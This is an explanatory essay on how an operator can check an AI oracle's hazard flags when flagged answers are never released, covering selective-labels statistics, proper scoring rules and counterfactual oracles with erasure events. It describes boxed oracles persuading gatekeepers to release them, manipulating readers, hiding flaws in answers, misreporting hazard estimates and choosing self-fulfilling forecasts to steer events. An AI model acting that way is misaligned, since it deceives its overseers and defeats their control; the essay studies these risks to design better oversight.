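# Checking an oracle's hazard flags when the flagged answers are never released

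## What is a hazard flag, and what does an operator see after one is raised?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. It can act on the world only through the text that people read. The appeal is that people could use a very capable system without letting it act freely. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

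Some of the remaining danger comes from the answers themselves. One precaution is to have the oracle put a hazard flag on any answer it judges too harmful to release, and then to keep the flagged answers from every reader. "Operator" here means the people who run the oracle and decide what to release.

If the operator withholds every flagged answer, nobody finds out what releasing one would have done. A correct warning and a false alarm look the same in the operator's record, because in both cases the answer was withheld and no harm followed. Whether anyone can still check the flags depends on exactly what is missing from that record.

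### How an answer can do harm

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky separated the ways a naive oracle could fail from the things that could go wrong even if the basic scenario worked. Hazard flags mostly concern the second group, because people still read the answers even if the oracle stays contained and does nothing except answer.

Dangerous knowledge is the simpler problem. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, when the information may do harm or equip somebody to do harm. Checking an oracle's answers for accuracy therefore won't screen out these hazards. A correct genetic sequence for a lethal pathogen, Bostrom's example of a "data hazard", would pass every such check. Even without details, the idea of making a bomb from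 a fission reaction may be all that a well-prepared developer needs (an "idea hazard"). An operator also cannot clear an answer just because every fact in it is public, since the answer may direct somebody who wants to do damage to the fact that matters, sparing them a search through a great many possibilities (an "attention hazard").

The other problem is that an oracle could manipulate its reader. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, called social engineering the most dangerous tool of a boxed AI. Some of his evidence is thin, since it comes from only five text conversations in which a human, Yudkowsky, played the AI. He persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of them, though the gatekeepers stood to win ten dollars for keeping him in. But Armstrong's other worries apply even if the AI stays confined. An oracle could provide brilliant technology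 with an undetectable flaw, or push human development in some direction through the content of its answers. Armstrong suggests limiting the output to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would slow persuasion, but he concedes that an oracle could still steer human development through the content of those answers.

A commenter on Armstrong's LessWrong forum post *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI* imagined an exchange that has both problems. Someone asks an oracle how to minimize the number of future human deaths. The oracle replies with a string of DNA letters and an instruction to insert it into one's own genome. The reader doesn't know what the string does, and another commenter pointed out that anything that stops births and quickly kills everyone alive would satisfy the request as worded.

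### Asking the oracle about its own answers

The same thread contains what appears to be the earliest clear statement of the idea that an oracle could do the screening. One participant asked how long it would be before someone put a question that "returns dangerous knowledge". The reply was that people could ask a truly safe oracle about the consequences of doing certain things, and of knowing certain things. (A commenter there calls Armstrong's oracle paper new, which puts the exchange at about 2011 or 2012.)

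The proposal is one sentence long, gives no mechanism, and depends mostly on the oracle being "truly safe". That may be a fair assumption for dangerous knowledge, since an oracle with no stake in the matter could accurately report that a pathogen sequence is deadly. But it assumes away the problem of manipulation, because an oracle that writes text to steer its reader has every reason to leave the flag off.

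Splitting the work between systems would remove some of that conflict. In the comments on *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant proposed a set of specialised oracles around the main AI. One would record every input and output and would always be asked whether the AI is lying. Another would filter forbidden material out of the inputs. Outside parties could validate and certify each guard. But a lie detector would miss every hazard in Bostrom's catalogue, since those answers are true. And to certify a guard against hazards, an examiner needs cases in which the right verdict is known, which a policy of withholding answers doesn't produce.

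### The flag as a forecast about an action

The claim "This answer is dangerous" is too vague to be right or wrong. In *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked LessWrong readers for examples, and one objected that the question alone reveals very little about the risk. The risk also depends on the oracle's design, goals and background knowledge, the containment around it, and what people do with the answer, so a question that is safe in one setting can be unsafe in another.

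A checkable hazard flag has to specify an action and a result: *if the operator releases this answer to these readers, harm H follows within time T*. H might be a death traceable to someone who used the answer, and T might be one year. The flag can be a yes or no, or a probability such as 0.7.

The operator has to choose H and T beforehand, and both choices affect which harms are flagged. Bostrom notes that information can harm a criminal by helping the police arrest him, and that this can be a good thing, so choosing H means deciding whose injuries count. A short T leaves out slow harms. If Armstrong's hidden flaw surfaces in the third year, a one-year forecast of "no harm" is still correct.

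Each answer has two possible outcomes. H(released) is 1 if the harm follows within time T of release, and 0 otherwise. H(withheld) is 1 if the same harm happens over the same period while the answer is withheld, and 0 otherwise. The operator can't both release and withhold the same answer at the same time, so only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. The flag is a claim about H(released), but an operator who withholds the answer sees only H(withheld).

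Suppose the operator locks up the DNA string and no harm occurs over the next year. One would expect that whether the flag was right or the string was harmless, because the string was never released.

H may still happen during the year if the answer is withheld, because somebody else may work out the same answer independently. The refusal can also leak information. Bostrom observes that an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable, and a user who reads "withheld as hazardous" learns that a hazardous answer exists. In such cases H(released) and H(withheld) may both be 1, which means the forecast is correct but withholding the answer doesn't prevent the harm. Release makes the difference only when H(released) is 1 and H(withheld) is 0. For simplicity, we assume from here on that H would never happen without the answer, so H(withheld) is always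 0 and "harm follows release" means the same as "release causes harm".

When the flag is a probability, the operator also needs a release rule to turn the number into a decision. If the harm would be 20 times as bad as a typical answer is useful, withholding is the better choice whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/20, or 0.05. An answer with a true risk of 0.10 should be withheld, even though nine out of ten such answers would have done no harm. Many false alarms therefore don't prove that the oracle is bad. The operator needs to know whether answers flagged at 0.10 are harmful about one time in ten or closer to one in a hundred, because at one in a hundred they should be released.

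### A thousand answers

For example, an oracle might produce 1,000 answers and flag 100 of them with a plain "yes". The operator withholds all 100 and releases the other 900 to readers. Harm follows 9 of the released answers within time T.

| | Release leads to harm | Release leads to no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged and withheld** | *empty* (correct warnings) | *empty* (false alarms) | 100 |
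| **Not flagged and released** | 9 (misses) | 891 | 900 |

The lower row is complete. The oracle missed 9 harmful answers, and an answer it cleared had a 1% chance of leading to harm. In the upper row, the operator knows only the total.

Let *x* be the number of flagged answers that would have done harm. The share of flags that were correct is *x*/100, and the share of all harmful answers that the oracle caught is *x*/(*x* + 9). Anyone judging the flags will want one of these two figures, and both depend on *x*.

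If *x* is 90, the oracle is superb: nine flags in ten were correct, and it caught 90 of the 99 harmful answers. If *x* is 1, the flags were worthless. One flagged answer in a hundred was harmful, exactly the rate among the answers that the oracle cleared, and the operator would have done as well by drawing 100 answers out of a hat. The operator holds the same table in both cases. (Further assumptions may narrow the range of *x*, but the assumptions have to come from outside the table.)

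Testers can check an oracle's accuracy without releasing its answers. Armstrong proposes asking an oracle only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and then exhaustively testing perhaps a thousand of its answers. The tester picks these at random after the oracle has answered, so the oracle cannot tell which ones will be tested. This could give a good estimate of how truthful the oracle is. The same method cannot establish whether releasing an answer would lead to harm, because that depends on what people outside the test would do with it.

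### What the missing outcomes are for

An operator might want to fill the two empty cells to measure how good the flags are, to train an oracle that flags better, or to give the oracle a reason to report honestly. These aims are easy to confuse, but they need different feedback.

Measurement needs the least detail, only a decent estimate of *x*. The operator could get one from the outcomes of some flagged answers, provided it is clear how those answers were picked. The oracle never has to learn the results.

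Knowing that 40 of the 100 flags were correct is of little use for training, because it does not show which 40. A learning algorithm needs the outcome for each answer, and enough varied cases to learn what separates harmful answers from harmless ones. Human verdicts could replace outcomes, but Armstrong warns that an oracle trained on human feedback learns which responses bring reward and builds an extensive model of the people who give it. Flags trained that way might track what alarms the graders rather than what is harmful.

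Honesty is a separate matter, because an oracle could estimate a hazard well and report a different number. A better record of past flags does not prevent this by itself. Honest reporting depends on how the oracle's reward for a report is tied to what happens afterwards, and the operator has to set that rule before the oracle reports. The problem may not arise for every oracle. Bostrom's book, as *Superintelligence 15* summarises it, allows that an oracle could be either a rational agent confined to answering questions or a mere tool with nothing like an agent's goals. A tool would have no motive to distort its flags, so measurement and training would be enough. Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted in the same post, doubts that an oracle can be free of goals, since a system must pursue something even to decide how to think about a question. An operator who cannot tell which kind of oracle they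 have should plan for an agent.

### Paying for an honest probability

The standard instrument for honesty is a proper scoring rule: a formula that pays for a forecast once the outcome is known, and that pays most, on average, for an honest forecast. Let *p* be the probability of harm that the oracle reports, and let *y* be 1 if the harm happens and 0 if it does not. The quadratic rule pays

1 − (*y* − *p*)².

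Suppose the oracle's real estimate of the probability of harm is 0.7 and it reports 0.7. If the harm happens, it scores 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. If not, it scores 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. By its own estimate, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79.

Exaggeration costs it something. A report of 0.95 would earn 0.9975 if the harm happens and only 0.0975 if it does not, which averages 0.7275. Playing the hazard down to 0.5 would earn 0.75 either way. The general pattern takes a line of algebra. If the real estimate is *q*, the expected payment for reporting *p* is

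1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)².

The report affects only the last term, which is a loss equal to the square of the difference between the report and the honest number. This loss is zero when *p* equals *q*.

A plausible reward formula can lead the oracle to misreport its estimate. Suppose the operator set the reward to 1 − |*y* − *p*|, where |*y* − *p*| is the distance between outcome and forecast. If the oracle's real estimate is 0.7, its expected reward is 0.3 + 0.4*p*. This rises until *p* reaches 1, so the oracle would do best by claiming to be certain.

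The operator can apply the quadratic rule only after observing *y*, which here is H(released). Almost any cautious release rule will withhold an answer that the oracle flags at 0.7, so the operator never learns whether the flag should score 0.91 or 0.51. The operator also cannot record the quiet year as *y* = 0, because the quiet year is H(withheld). Using it would give the oracle 0.51 for every such warning, as if each one had been a false alarm.

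## What can the record of released answers say about the withheld ones?

Without further assumptions, an operator who withholds every flagged answer can learn nothing from the outcomes of released answers about what the withheld ones would have done. This is true of the 900 released answers in the example, which all have known outcomes, and would still be true if longer use of the oracle added thousands more.

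### Why every harm rate fits the record

Let *r* be the share of flagged answers whose release would cause harm. If the operator withholds every flagged answer, the record of released answers is consistent with any value of *r* from 0 to 100%.

To prove this, suppose each flagged answer would cause harm with probability *r* if released, where *r* can be any value from 0 to 1, and everything about the unflagged answers stays fixed. The operator stores the text of every answer, its flag, the decision to release or withhold it, and the outcome of each released answer. None of these depends on *r*, because *r* concerns only H(released) for withheld answers. Any given record is therefore equally likely whether *r* is 0, 0.4 or 1. Any estimate of *r* must be calculated from this record, so the same record gives the same estimate whatever the true value of *r*. Statisticians call such a quantity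 "not identified".

The proof holds for any number of answers, so collecting more doesn't help. With 9 harms among 900 released answers, the usual 95% interval for the harm rate among released answers runs from about 0.5% to 1.9%. With 900 harms among 90,000, that interval would shrink to between 0.94% and 1.07%, but the range for *r* would still be 0 to 100%.

Other quantities have narrower limits, because the flagged answers are only a tenth of the total. If *f* is the share of answers that the oracle flags and *m* is the harm rate among released answers, then releasing everything would have caused harm at a rate of

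(1 − *f*)*m* + *f r*.

In the example this is 0.009 + 0.1*r*, which lies between 0.9% and 10.9%. The two limits are always *f* apart, so an operator knows less when the oracle flags more answers. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, use limits of this kind to audit algorithms, following work by the economist Charles Manski in 1989.

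| | If no flagged answer was harmful | If all 100 were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that were correct | 0% | 100% |
| Share of all harmful answers that the oracle caught | 0% | about 92% (100 of 109) |
| Harm rate if the operator had released everything | 0.9% | 10.9% |
| Share of all 1,000 verdicts that were correct | 89.1% | 99.1% |
| Harm rate among released answers | 1% | 1% |

The operator knows only the bottom row of this table. It is still useful, because a rise from 1% to 3% would be a sign that more hazards were getting through. But a low figure doesn't prove that the flags are good, since random flags could produce the same 1%.

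The oracle also can't be called 99% accurate just because 891 of the 900 answers it cleared were harmless. Liu and colleagues warn that figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate accuracy, for example if the defendants whom judges refused to release would not have reoffended. Here the figure could be almost ten percentage points too high if the withheld answers were all harmless.

The operator also can't tell whether withholding the 100 answers was worthwhile. At the earlier threshold of 0.05, it was worthwhile only if more than 5 of them were harmful. If the operator assumes that flagged answers are at least as dangerous as cleared ones, the lower limit on how many flagged answers are harmful rises from 0 to 1 in 100, which still doesn't settle the question.

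However, the operator can sometimes compare two sets of flags without knowing how good either is. Suppose a rival system examines the same 1,000 answers. It agrees with 97 of the oracle's 100 flags, clears the other 3 answers, and flags 20 that the operator released, of which 6 proved harmful. The oracle made between 9 and 109 errors in total and the rival between 17 and 117. But on the 97 answers that both flagged, the two systems are right or wrong together, so those unknown outcomes cancel. Only 3 unknown outcomes matter, and whichever way they fall, the rival made between 5 and 11 more errors. (If the operator counts one miss as 20 false alarms, the rival wins instead, again whichever way they fall.)

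*How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) turns this idea into a general test. It computes the exact limits on the difference between two classifiers over every possible assignment of the missing outcomes, and certifies a winner only if that classifier wins under all of them. An operator could use this test to choose between flagging systems, but the better system might still be poor.

### Judges, doctors and missing outcomes

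Court records have the same gap. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) describe it in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail decisions. A judge releases some defendants before trial and detains others, partly by predicting who would fail to return to court. Detained defendants never get the chance to skip court, so anyone testing a prediction algorithm on court records has outcomes only for released defendants, who are not a random sample because judges chose them. Such data have *selective labels*, meaning that the outcome appears only for cases that received one of the possible decisions. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

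Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem for longer. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to Begg and Greenes's 1983 work on "verification bias", which arises when doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they selected for a definitive test. Some researchers add to the bias by recording untested patients as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, point out that doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend fewer tests for women than for men. An operator who scored withheld answers as harmless because the year was quiet would make the same mistake.

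The medical case is easier in one respect, because an untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a later test may reveal which. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between hidden labels, which exist for everyone, and labels that exist only once the decision-maker accepts a case. Harm from releasing an answer is of the second kind, since it can't occur unless the answer is released. Examining a withheld answer later may give reasons to expect harm, but it can't reveal an outcome that never happened.

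### Why the released answers are a poor guide

An operator could try to use the released answers to predict whether the flagged ones would be harmful. This would mean recording some visible features of each answer, such as its topic and level of detail, fitting a statistical model of harm to the released answers, and applying it to the withheld ones. But the model would estimate how often harm follows *when the oracle has cleared an answer*, and that may not carry over to flagged answers, for two reasons.

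The oracle may flag answers based on information the operator cannot see. Human decision-makers often do the same. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a physician who considers real-time test results that are unavailable to a model working from medical records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations are misleading if they ignore hidden information that affects both the decision and the outcome. An oracle is likely to be an extreme case, since people would build one largely to learn things they don't know.

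For instance, 50 answers might contain genetic sequences that all look alike to the operator. The oracle clears 30, which cause no harm when released, and flags the other 20. A model fitted to the released answers would predict no harm from the flagged ones. Yet if the oracle can recognise dangerous sequences, all 20 may be dangerous. The prediction is sound only if, among answers that look alike to the operator, the flagged ones are no more harmful than the cleared ones. This assumes that the flags add no information about harm beyond what the operator can already see, which is the very thing the operator needs to test.

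The other reason is that there may be no released answers that resemble the flagged ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) shows that the standard corrections then fail even if nothing is hidden. A common correction gives each observed case a weight of one divided by its chance of being observed, so that a case with a one-in-ten chance stands for ten cases. This fails when the chance is zero, because there is no case to weight. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, and records about other defendants cannot fill that gap, however many there are. Chang and Wiens call such gaps "holes" in the training data and note that decisions based on thresholds tend to produce them. An oracle that flags every answer about pathogen synthesis would leave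 a hole where the operator most wants information.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied this kind of gap in the record using 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the data show whether a child was later placed outside the home only for investigated referrals. So that they would know the missing answers, the researchers altered the data to make the referrals that workers dismissed harmless. A model trained on the investigated referrals failed to generalise to those that workers had confidently, and correctly, dismissed. Tests on investigated referrals did not reveal this failure, which appeared only when the researchers added the dismissed referrals to the test.

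On the unaltered data, the model gave fairly low risk scores to the referrals that workers confidently dismissed, so extrapolation doesn't always go wrong. But an operator who has only released answers cannot tell whether it has. (The researchers' remedy is to use the experts' verdict as the missing outcome wherever experts agree.)

An oracle that follows a fixed rule leaves the operator with at least one of two problems. If the operator can see everything that determines a flag, the flag is predictable from what the operator sees, so no released answer matches a flagged one in every relevant respect. If the operator can't see everything that determines a flag, the oracle may be flagging answers for reasons the operator can't see.

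### Comparing a strict oracle with a lenient one

Courts have one advantage over this operator because they have many judges. A defendant whom one judge detains might have gone free under a more lenient judge, and if courts assign cases at random, we can learn about the strict judge's decisions from the lenient judge's records. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out how much we can learn this way.

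The same approach could work with two versions of an oracle's flagging system. Suppose the operator randomly divides 2,000 answers between a strict version A and a lenient version B, and releases whatever the assigned version clears.

| | Flagged and withheld | Released | Harms among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version A** | 100 | 900 | 9 |
| **Version B** | 40 | 960 | 33 |

Version B released 33 harmful answers and the outcomes of 40 others are missing, so its thousand must contain between 33 and 73 harmful answers. Because the division was random, A's thousand should contain about the same number, ignoring sampling error. A released 9 of them, so between 24 and 64 of its 100 flags were correct, and it caught between 73% and 88% of the harmful answers. A's record alone gave ranges of 0 to 100 correct flags and 0% to 92% of harmful answers caught. The narrower ranges depended on B releasing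 more harmful answers, and its readers suffered 24 more harms than A's.

Chen and colleagues prove that limits calculated this way are tight, meaning that any value between them fits the data. The limits depend on several assumptions:

- The assignment must be random, or at least unrelated to how dangerous an answer is once the operator has taken its visible features into account.
- The versions must differ in what they release.
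- The choice of version must affect the outcome only through the decision to release.

The last assumption is the most troublesome for oracles. A defendant is the same person whichever judge hears the case, but two versions of an oracle would probably write different answers to the same question, and one answer might be more harmful than the other. The operator would need to have both versions judge the same set of answers.

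Dividing B's 24 additional harms by its 60 additional releases gives 40%. This is the harm rate among answers that A flags and B releases only if A flags everything that B flags, which may be false. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example of two judges who decide whether people were negligent. One finds 95% of the negligent people liable and 5% of the careful ones. The other finds 55% and 45% liable. The first judge finds more people liable overall (59% against 51%) but far fewer of the careful ones. A new version of an oracle could likewise flag more answers in total and still clear many that the old version flagged.

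To get an exact harm rate for all answers, Chen and colleagues need a further condition: an answer's hidden features may affect how much its release depends on the assigned version, and may affect its chance of causing harm, but these two effects must be uncorrelated. With two versions, the resulting formula is

(0.033 − 0.009) / (0.96 − 0.90) = 0.40.

This cannot be the harm rate among all answers, because B's record shows that rate is at most 7.3%. The formula treats the answers on which the versions disagree as typical of all answers, but they aren't typical if both versions flag the most dangerous ones. Chen and colleagues regard the condition as very strong and often implausible. They also tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with ten simulated loan officers. Classifiers trained using the limits did better than those trained using the exact formula, even when the formula's condition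 held, perhaps because the formula's ratio is hard to estimate.

Lenient records can also help test a new flagging system. Lakkaraju and colleagues use a method called contraction, which starts from the cases that the most lenient decision-maker released. Here, the operator would have the new system flag 60 of B's 960 released answers, count the harms among the remaining 900, and compare the count with A's 9. But this comparison gives no information about the 40 answers that B withheld.

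None of these comparisons is possible with a single fixed oracle, because it always flags a given answer the same way, and a second copy would too. The lower and upper limits go back to 0.9% and 10.9%. Variation has to come from a different flagging system or from chance, for example if the operator releases some flagged answers at random.

### What happens when the oracle learns from its own record

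The analysis so far assumes that the oracle stays fixed, but the operator would probably retrain it as new outcomes came in. When a released answer causes harm, the retrained oracle can learn to flag similar answers, so misses tend to disappear over time. False alarms can last indefinitely, because a flagged answer is never released and so produces no outcome that could correct the oracle.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example in which this goes as badly as possible. (Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the population they are about, but the example works even if the population never changes.) Translated from loans to answers, the example has familiar answers, with a feature *s* = 1, and unfamiliar answers, with *s* = −1. Familiar answers make up 10% of the total and unfamiliar answers 90%.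 Every answer is safe to release.

The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum *B*. Its estimate of the chance that an answer is safe is

1 / (1 + e^(−θ*s*)),

and it releases an answer if this is at least one half. If θ is 0, the estimate is one half for everything and the model releases everything. If θ is even slightly above 0, it releases only the familiar answers.

Training picks the θ that minimises the average log loss, a standard penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happened. With outcomes for all answers, the average loss would be

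0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

This rises with θ throughout the permitted range, so training would set θ to 0 and the model would release everything. But if the model starts with θ above 0, outcomes arrive only for familiar answers. The loss on those is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so training raises θ to its maximum, *B*.

Suppose *B* is 3 and θ starts at 0.1. The model at first gives unfamiliar answers a 52% chance of being hazardous. After one round of retraining, it gives them a 95% chance, although all of them are safe. The estimate will stay at 95% however often the operator retrains the model, and every answer it releases will turn out to be safe, as the model predicted.

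The example is artificial because the model has only one adjustable number, so anything that lowers its hazard estimate for familiar answers raises its estimate for unfamiliar ones. A more flexible model trained on the released answers might rate every answer as safe and start releasing the unfamiliar ones, and the results might confirm that they were safe. Retraining therefore does not always entrench false alarms, but an operator cannot rely on it to remove them.

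Valdrighi and colleagues propose bringing the withheld cases back into the training. For each one, the operator sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance that it is safe, and the model trains against a smoothed version of the worst case within those limits. For released cases, it uses the real outcome. If nothing is known about a withheld case, the limits are 0 and 1. To narrow them, the operator assumes that similar cases have similar chances of being safe, differing by at most a constant *L* for each unit of distance between them.

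In the one-parameter example, the result depends heavily on those limits. With limits of 0 and 1, the remedy gives θ = ln(10/9), or about 0.105. This prevents the jump to 95%, but the model's hazard estimate is still 53%, and it withholds every unfamiliar answer. If *L* is 0.15, the unfamiliar answers must have at least a 0.7 chance of being safe, because they are 2 units from the familiar ones, which are always safe. With limits of 0.7 and 1, the remedy returns θ to 0 and the model releases everything.

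The researchers tested the remedy in a simulated lending market with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Using an *L* of 0.15, the correct value for the simulation, they narrowed the average gap between the limits for rejected applicants to about 0.08. The final model had an average loss of 0.336, close to that of a model trained with every outcome. The distance between the two models' parameters was 0.212, smaller than for any other method tested. When they set *L* 50% too high or too low, the loss stayed at 0.336 and the distance ranged from 0.159 to 0.282.

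These are good results for lending, where applicants with similar credit scores probably do repay at similar rates. Similar answers may differ more in hazard, since supplying one missing step could turn a harmless text into a usable recipe. The operator also cannot find the right *L* from the record. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that under a fixed threshold nobody can determine it from accepted cases alone. In their main experiments they assumed *L* was known, and in a separate one they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

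## Can a counterfactual oracle be scored on its hazard flags?

Under a fixed release rule, the operator sees no outcomes for flagged answers, and retraining cannot create them. A counterfactual oracle does not solve this problem, even though it learns from outputs that nobody reads. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes the design to stop an oracle from manipulating its readers. The design rewards only forecasts of what happens when nobody reads the answer, whereas a hazard flag forecasts what happens when people do.

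### Scoring an output that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle is designed to address forecasts that change what they forecast. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a respected question-answering system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the prediction comes true. An oracle rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to make such predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worse case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible outputs would get people to let it out.

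Their remedy has five steps:

1. The operator asks for the value of a measurable quantity *F*, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle outputs a number, *o*.
3. A random draw decides whether an *erasure event*, E, occurs. The chance of one is small.
4. If E does not occur, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operator shuts it down. Only then do people read *o*.
5. If E occurs, nobody ever reads *o*. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of *F*, and pays S(*F*, *o*), where S is a proper scoring rule.

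The whole reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(*F*, *o*),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise.

To find the output that pays best, take the quadratic rule S(*F*, *o*) = −(*F* − *o*)², and write 𝔼 for an average over possible outcomes. The oracle earns something other than zero only in erasure events, so its expected reward is

𝔼(R) = −P(E) · 𝔼[(*F* − *o*)² | E].

Let *m* = 𝔼(*F* | E), the average value of *F* when nobody reads the output. Changing *o* cannot change *m*, because an unread number has no effect on the share price. The expected reward then becomes

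−P(E) · [Var(*F* | E) + (*m* − *o*)²],

where Var(*F* | E) measures how much *F* varies for reasons outside the oracle's control. The oracle can affect only the last term, which is zero when *o* equals *m*. Its best answer is therefore 𝔼(*F* | E), and the same holds for any proper scoring rule. P(E) scales the reward but doesn't alter the best answer, so erasures can be rare.

Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to explain why this arrangement is safe. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads into it. When the oracle can earn a reward, no arrow leads from its answer to the world. The oracle therefore never has both a reason to influence the world and a means of doing so in the same episode.

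### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number *i* earned 26 − *i*, so profits ranged from 25 down to 0. If the forecast was public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would have earned 6 without a public forecast and the network publicly forecast 6, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

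The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error in those fell to zero. Its error stayed above zero in the other episodes because it kept forecasting 6 for a company that kept earning 7.8. The network was working correctly, since 6 is what the company would earn if nobody read the forecast. Under these rules, even a perfectly trained network would be wrong in the episodes that weren't erased by 30% of each company's undisturbed profit, which gives an average squared error of about 19.

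An oracle scored on its public forecasts would have predicted 10.5 instead, because the company would then earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, making the forecast exactly right. Erasure removes the reward for finding such self-fulfilling forecasts. It also removes all feedback on how reading the forecast changes the result, in this case from 6 to 7.8. That loss may be acceptable when forecasting profits, but not when forecasting the harm from reading an answer, because the effect of reading is then what the oracle has to predict.

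### What erasure teaches an oracle about harm

Suppose the oracle outputs an answer and a flag *p*, its forecast probability that harm H will follow if the operator releases the answer. In an erasure event, nobody reads the answer or the flag. The automatic system waits a year, sets *y* to 1 if H has happened and 0 if not, and gives the oracle a reward of 1 − (*y* − *p*)².

By the derivation above, the best flag is the chance of H when nobody reads the answer. This forecasts H(withheld), but the operator wanted a forecast of H(released). If H never happens without the answer, *y* is 0 in every erasure event and a flag of 0 always gets the full score, so with enough training the oracle would give every answer a flag of 0.

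The result is arguably worse if some harms happen anyway. Take two answers, each with its own stated harm:

| Answer | Stated harm | Chance if released | Chance if withheld | Best-paid flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New way to make a pathogen | Outbreak of that pathogen | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Advice on treating a common fever | Outbreak of that fever | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

An operator who withholds every answer flagged above 0.05 would release the pathogen recipe but not the fever advice. Checking the flags against erased episodes would show no errors, just as the network's error on erased companies fell to zero.

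The design could still reduce the need for some flags. An oracle that gets no reward when people read its answers has less reason to write manipulative ones. But the design doesn't reduce the need to flag dangerous knowledge, since the oracle is still rewarded for an accurate pathogen sequence that nobody reads.

Armstrong and O'Rourke recognised a general version of the difficulty. They note that asking a counterfactual oracle whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if the operators test the treatment when an erasure occurs. Armstrong applied the same principle in *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. In his example, the operators want to know which research team deserves funding, so they commit to picking two teams at random after an erasure, funding both for a year and comparing the results. Armstrong later reminded entrants that every question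 needs an automated way of checking the answer.

In a drug trial, the operators can hide the oracle's forecast and still give patients the drug, because the two are separate. Testing a hazard flag means testing the oracle's own text by having people read it. The operator can't hide the whole output and also test it, so the flag and the answer would have to go through separate channels.

### Erasing the flag and releasing the answer

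The operator could hide only the flag. With some probability *e*, nobody reads the flag, readers receive the answer regardless of the flag, and the automatic system scores the flag a year later. The rest of the time, the operator reads the flag and applies the usual release rule, and the oracle gets no reward.

This is the proper counterpart of the drug trial. In every scored episode, *y* is the right quantity, H(released), so an honest flag gets the best score.

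The drawback is that the operator sometimes releases answers the oracle has flagged as dangerous. In the example of a thousand answers, 100 of them flagged, setting *e* at 0.05 means releasing about five flagged answers. If 90 of the 100 were harmful, an average of 4.5 harmful answers would be released. Armstrong and O'Rourke let several questions share one erasure event by adding up the scores, but doing that here would release a whole batch of flagged answers at once.

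This repair is *spot-check release*, in which the operator releases a randomly chosen share of flagged answers to see what follows. The erasure probability *e* is the probability that a flagged answer is released. How much the operator can learn about the other flagged answers from a few such outcomes is a statistical question, and describing the releases as erasures doesn't change it.

Hiding the flag improves on a plain spot check because a flag that nobody reads can't affect the outcome it predicts, so only one number is correct. A reader who sees "hazard: 0.6" on an answer may handle it more carefully, or may conclude that it is worth stealing, so the outcome depends on the label as well as the text. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes the general problem. Once people act on a reported probability, several different reports may each be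 correct if announced, and any rule for choosing among them is a way to steer events. For instance, a label of 0.6 might attract enough malicious readers to make harm 60% likely, while a label of 0.02 attracts nobody and leaves the risk at 2%. Both flags would be accurate, and by choosing one the oracle would in effect be deciding whether the harm happens. Heitzig's remedy is an oracle that reports a set of values, which removes the choice.

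The flag has to stay hidden, though, and the operator must not seek a substitute for it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle may anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer. An operator about to release an answer without seeing its flag will badly want another opinion. Suppose a second checker stops 80% of the answers that would have done harm, and the scoring system records no harm for each of them. An answer with a 0.7 chance of causing harm now causes it only 14% of the time, so the best-scoring flag is 0.14. The operator could leave the stopped answers out of the scoring, but the scored sample would then lack the most suspicious answers, which is the selective-labels problem again.

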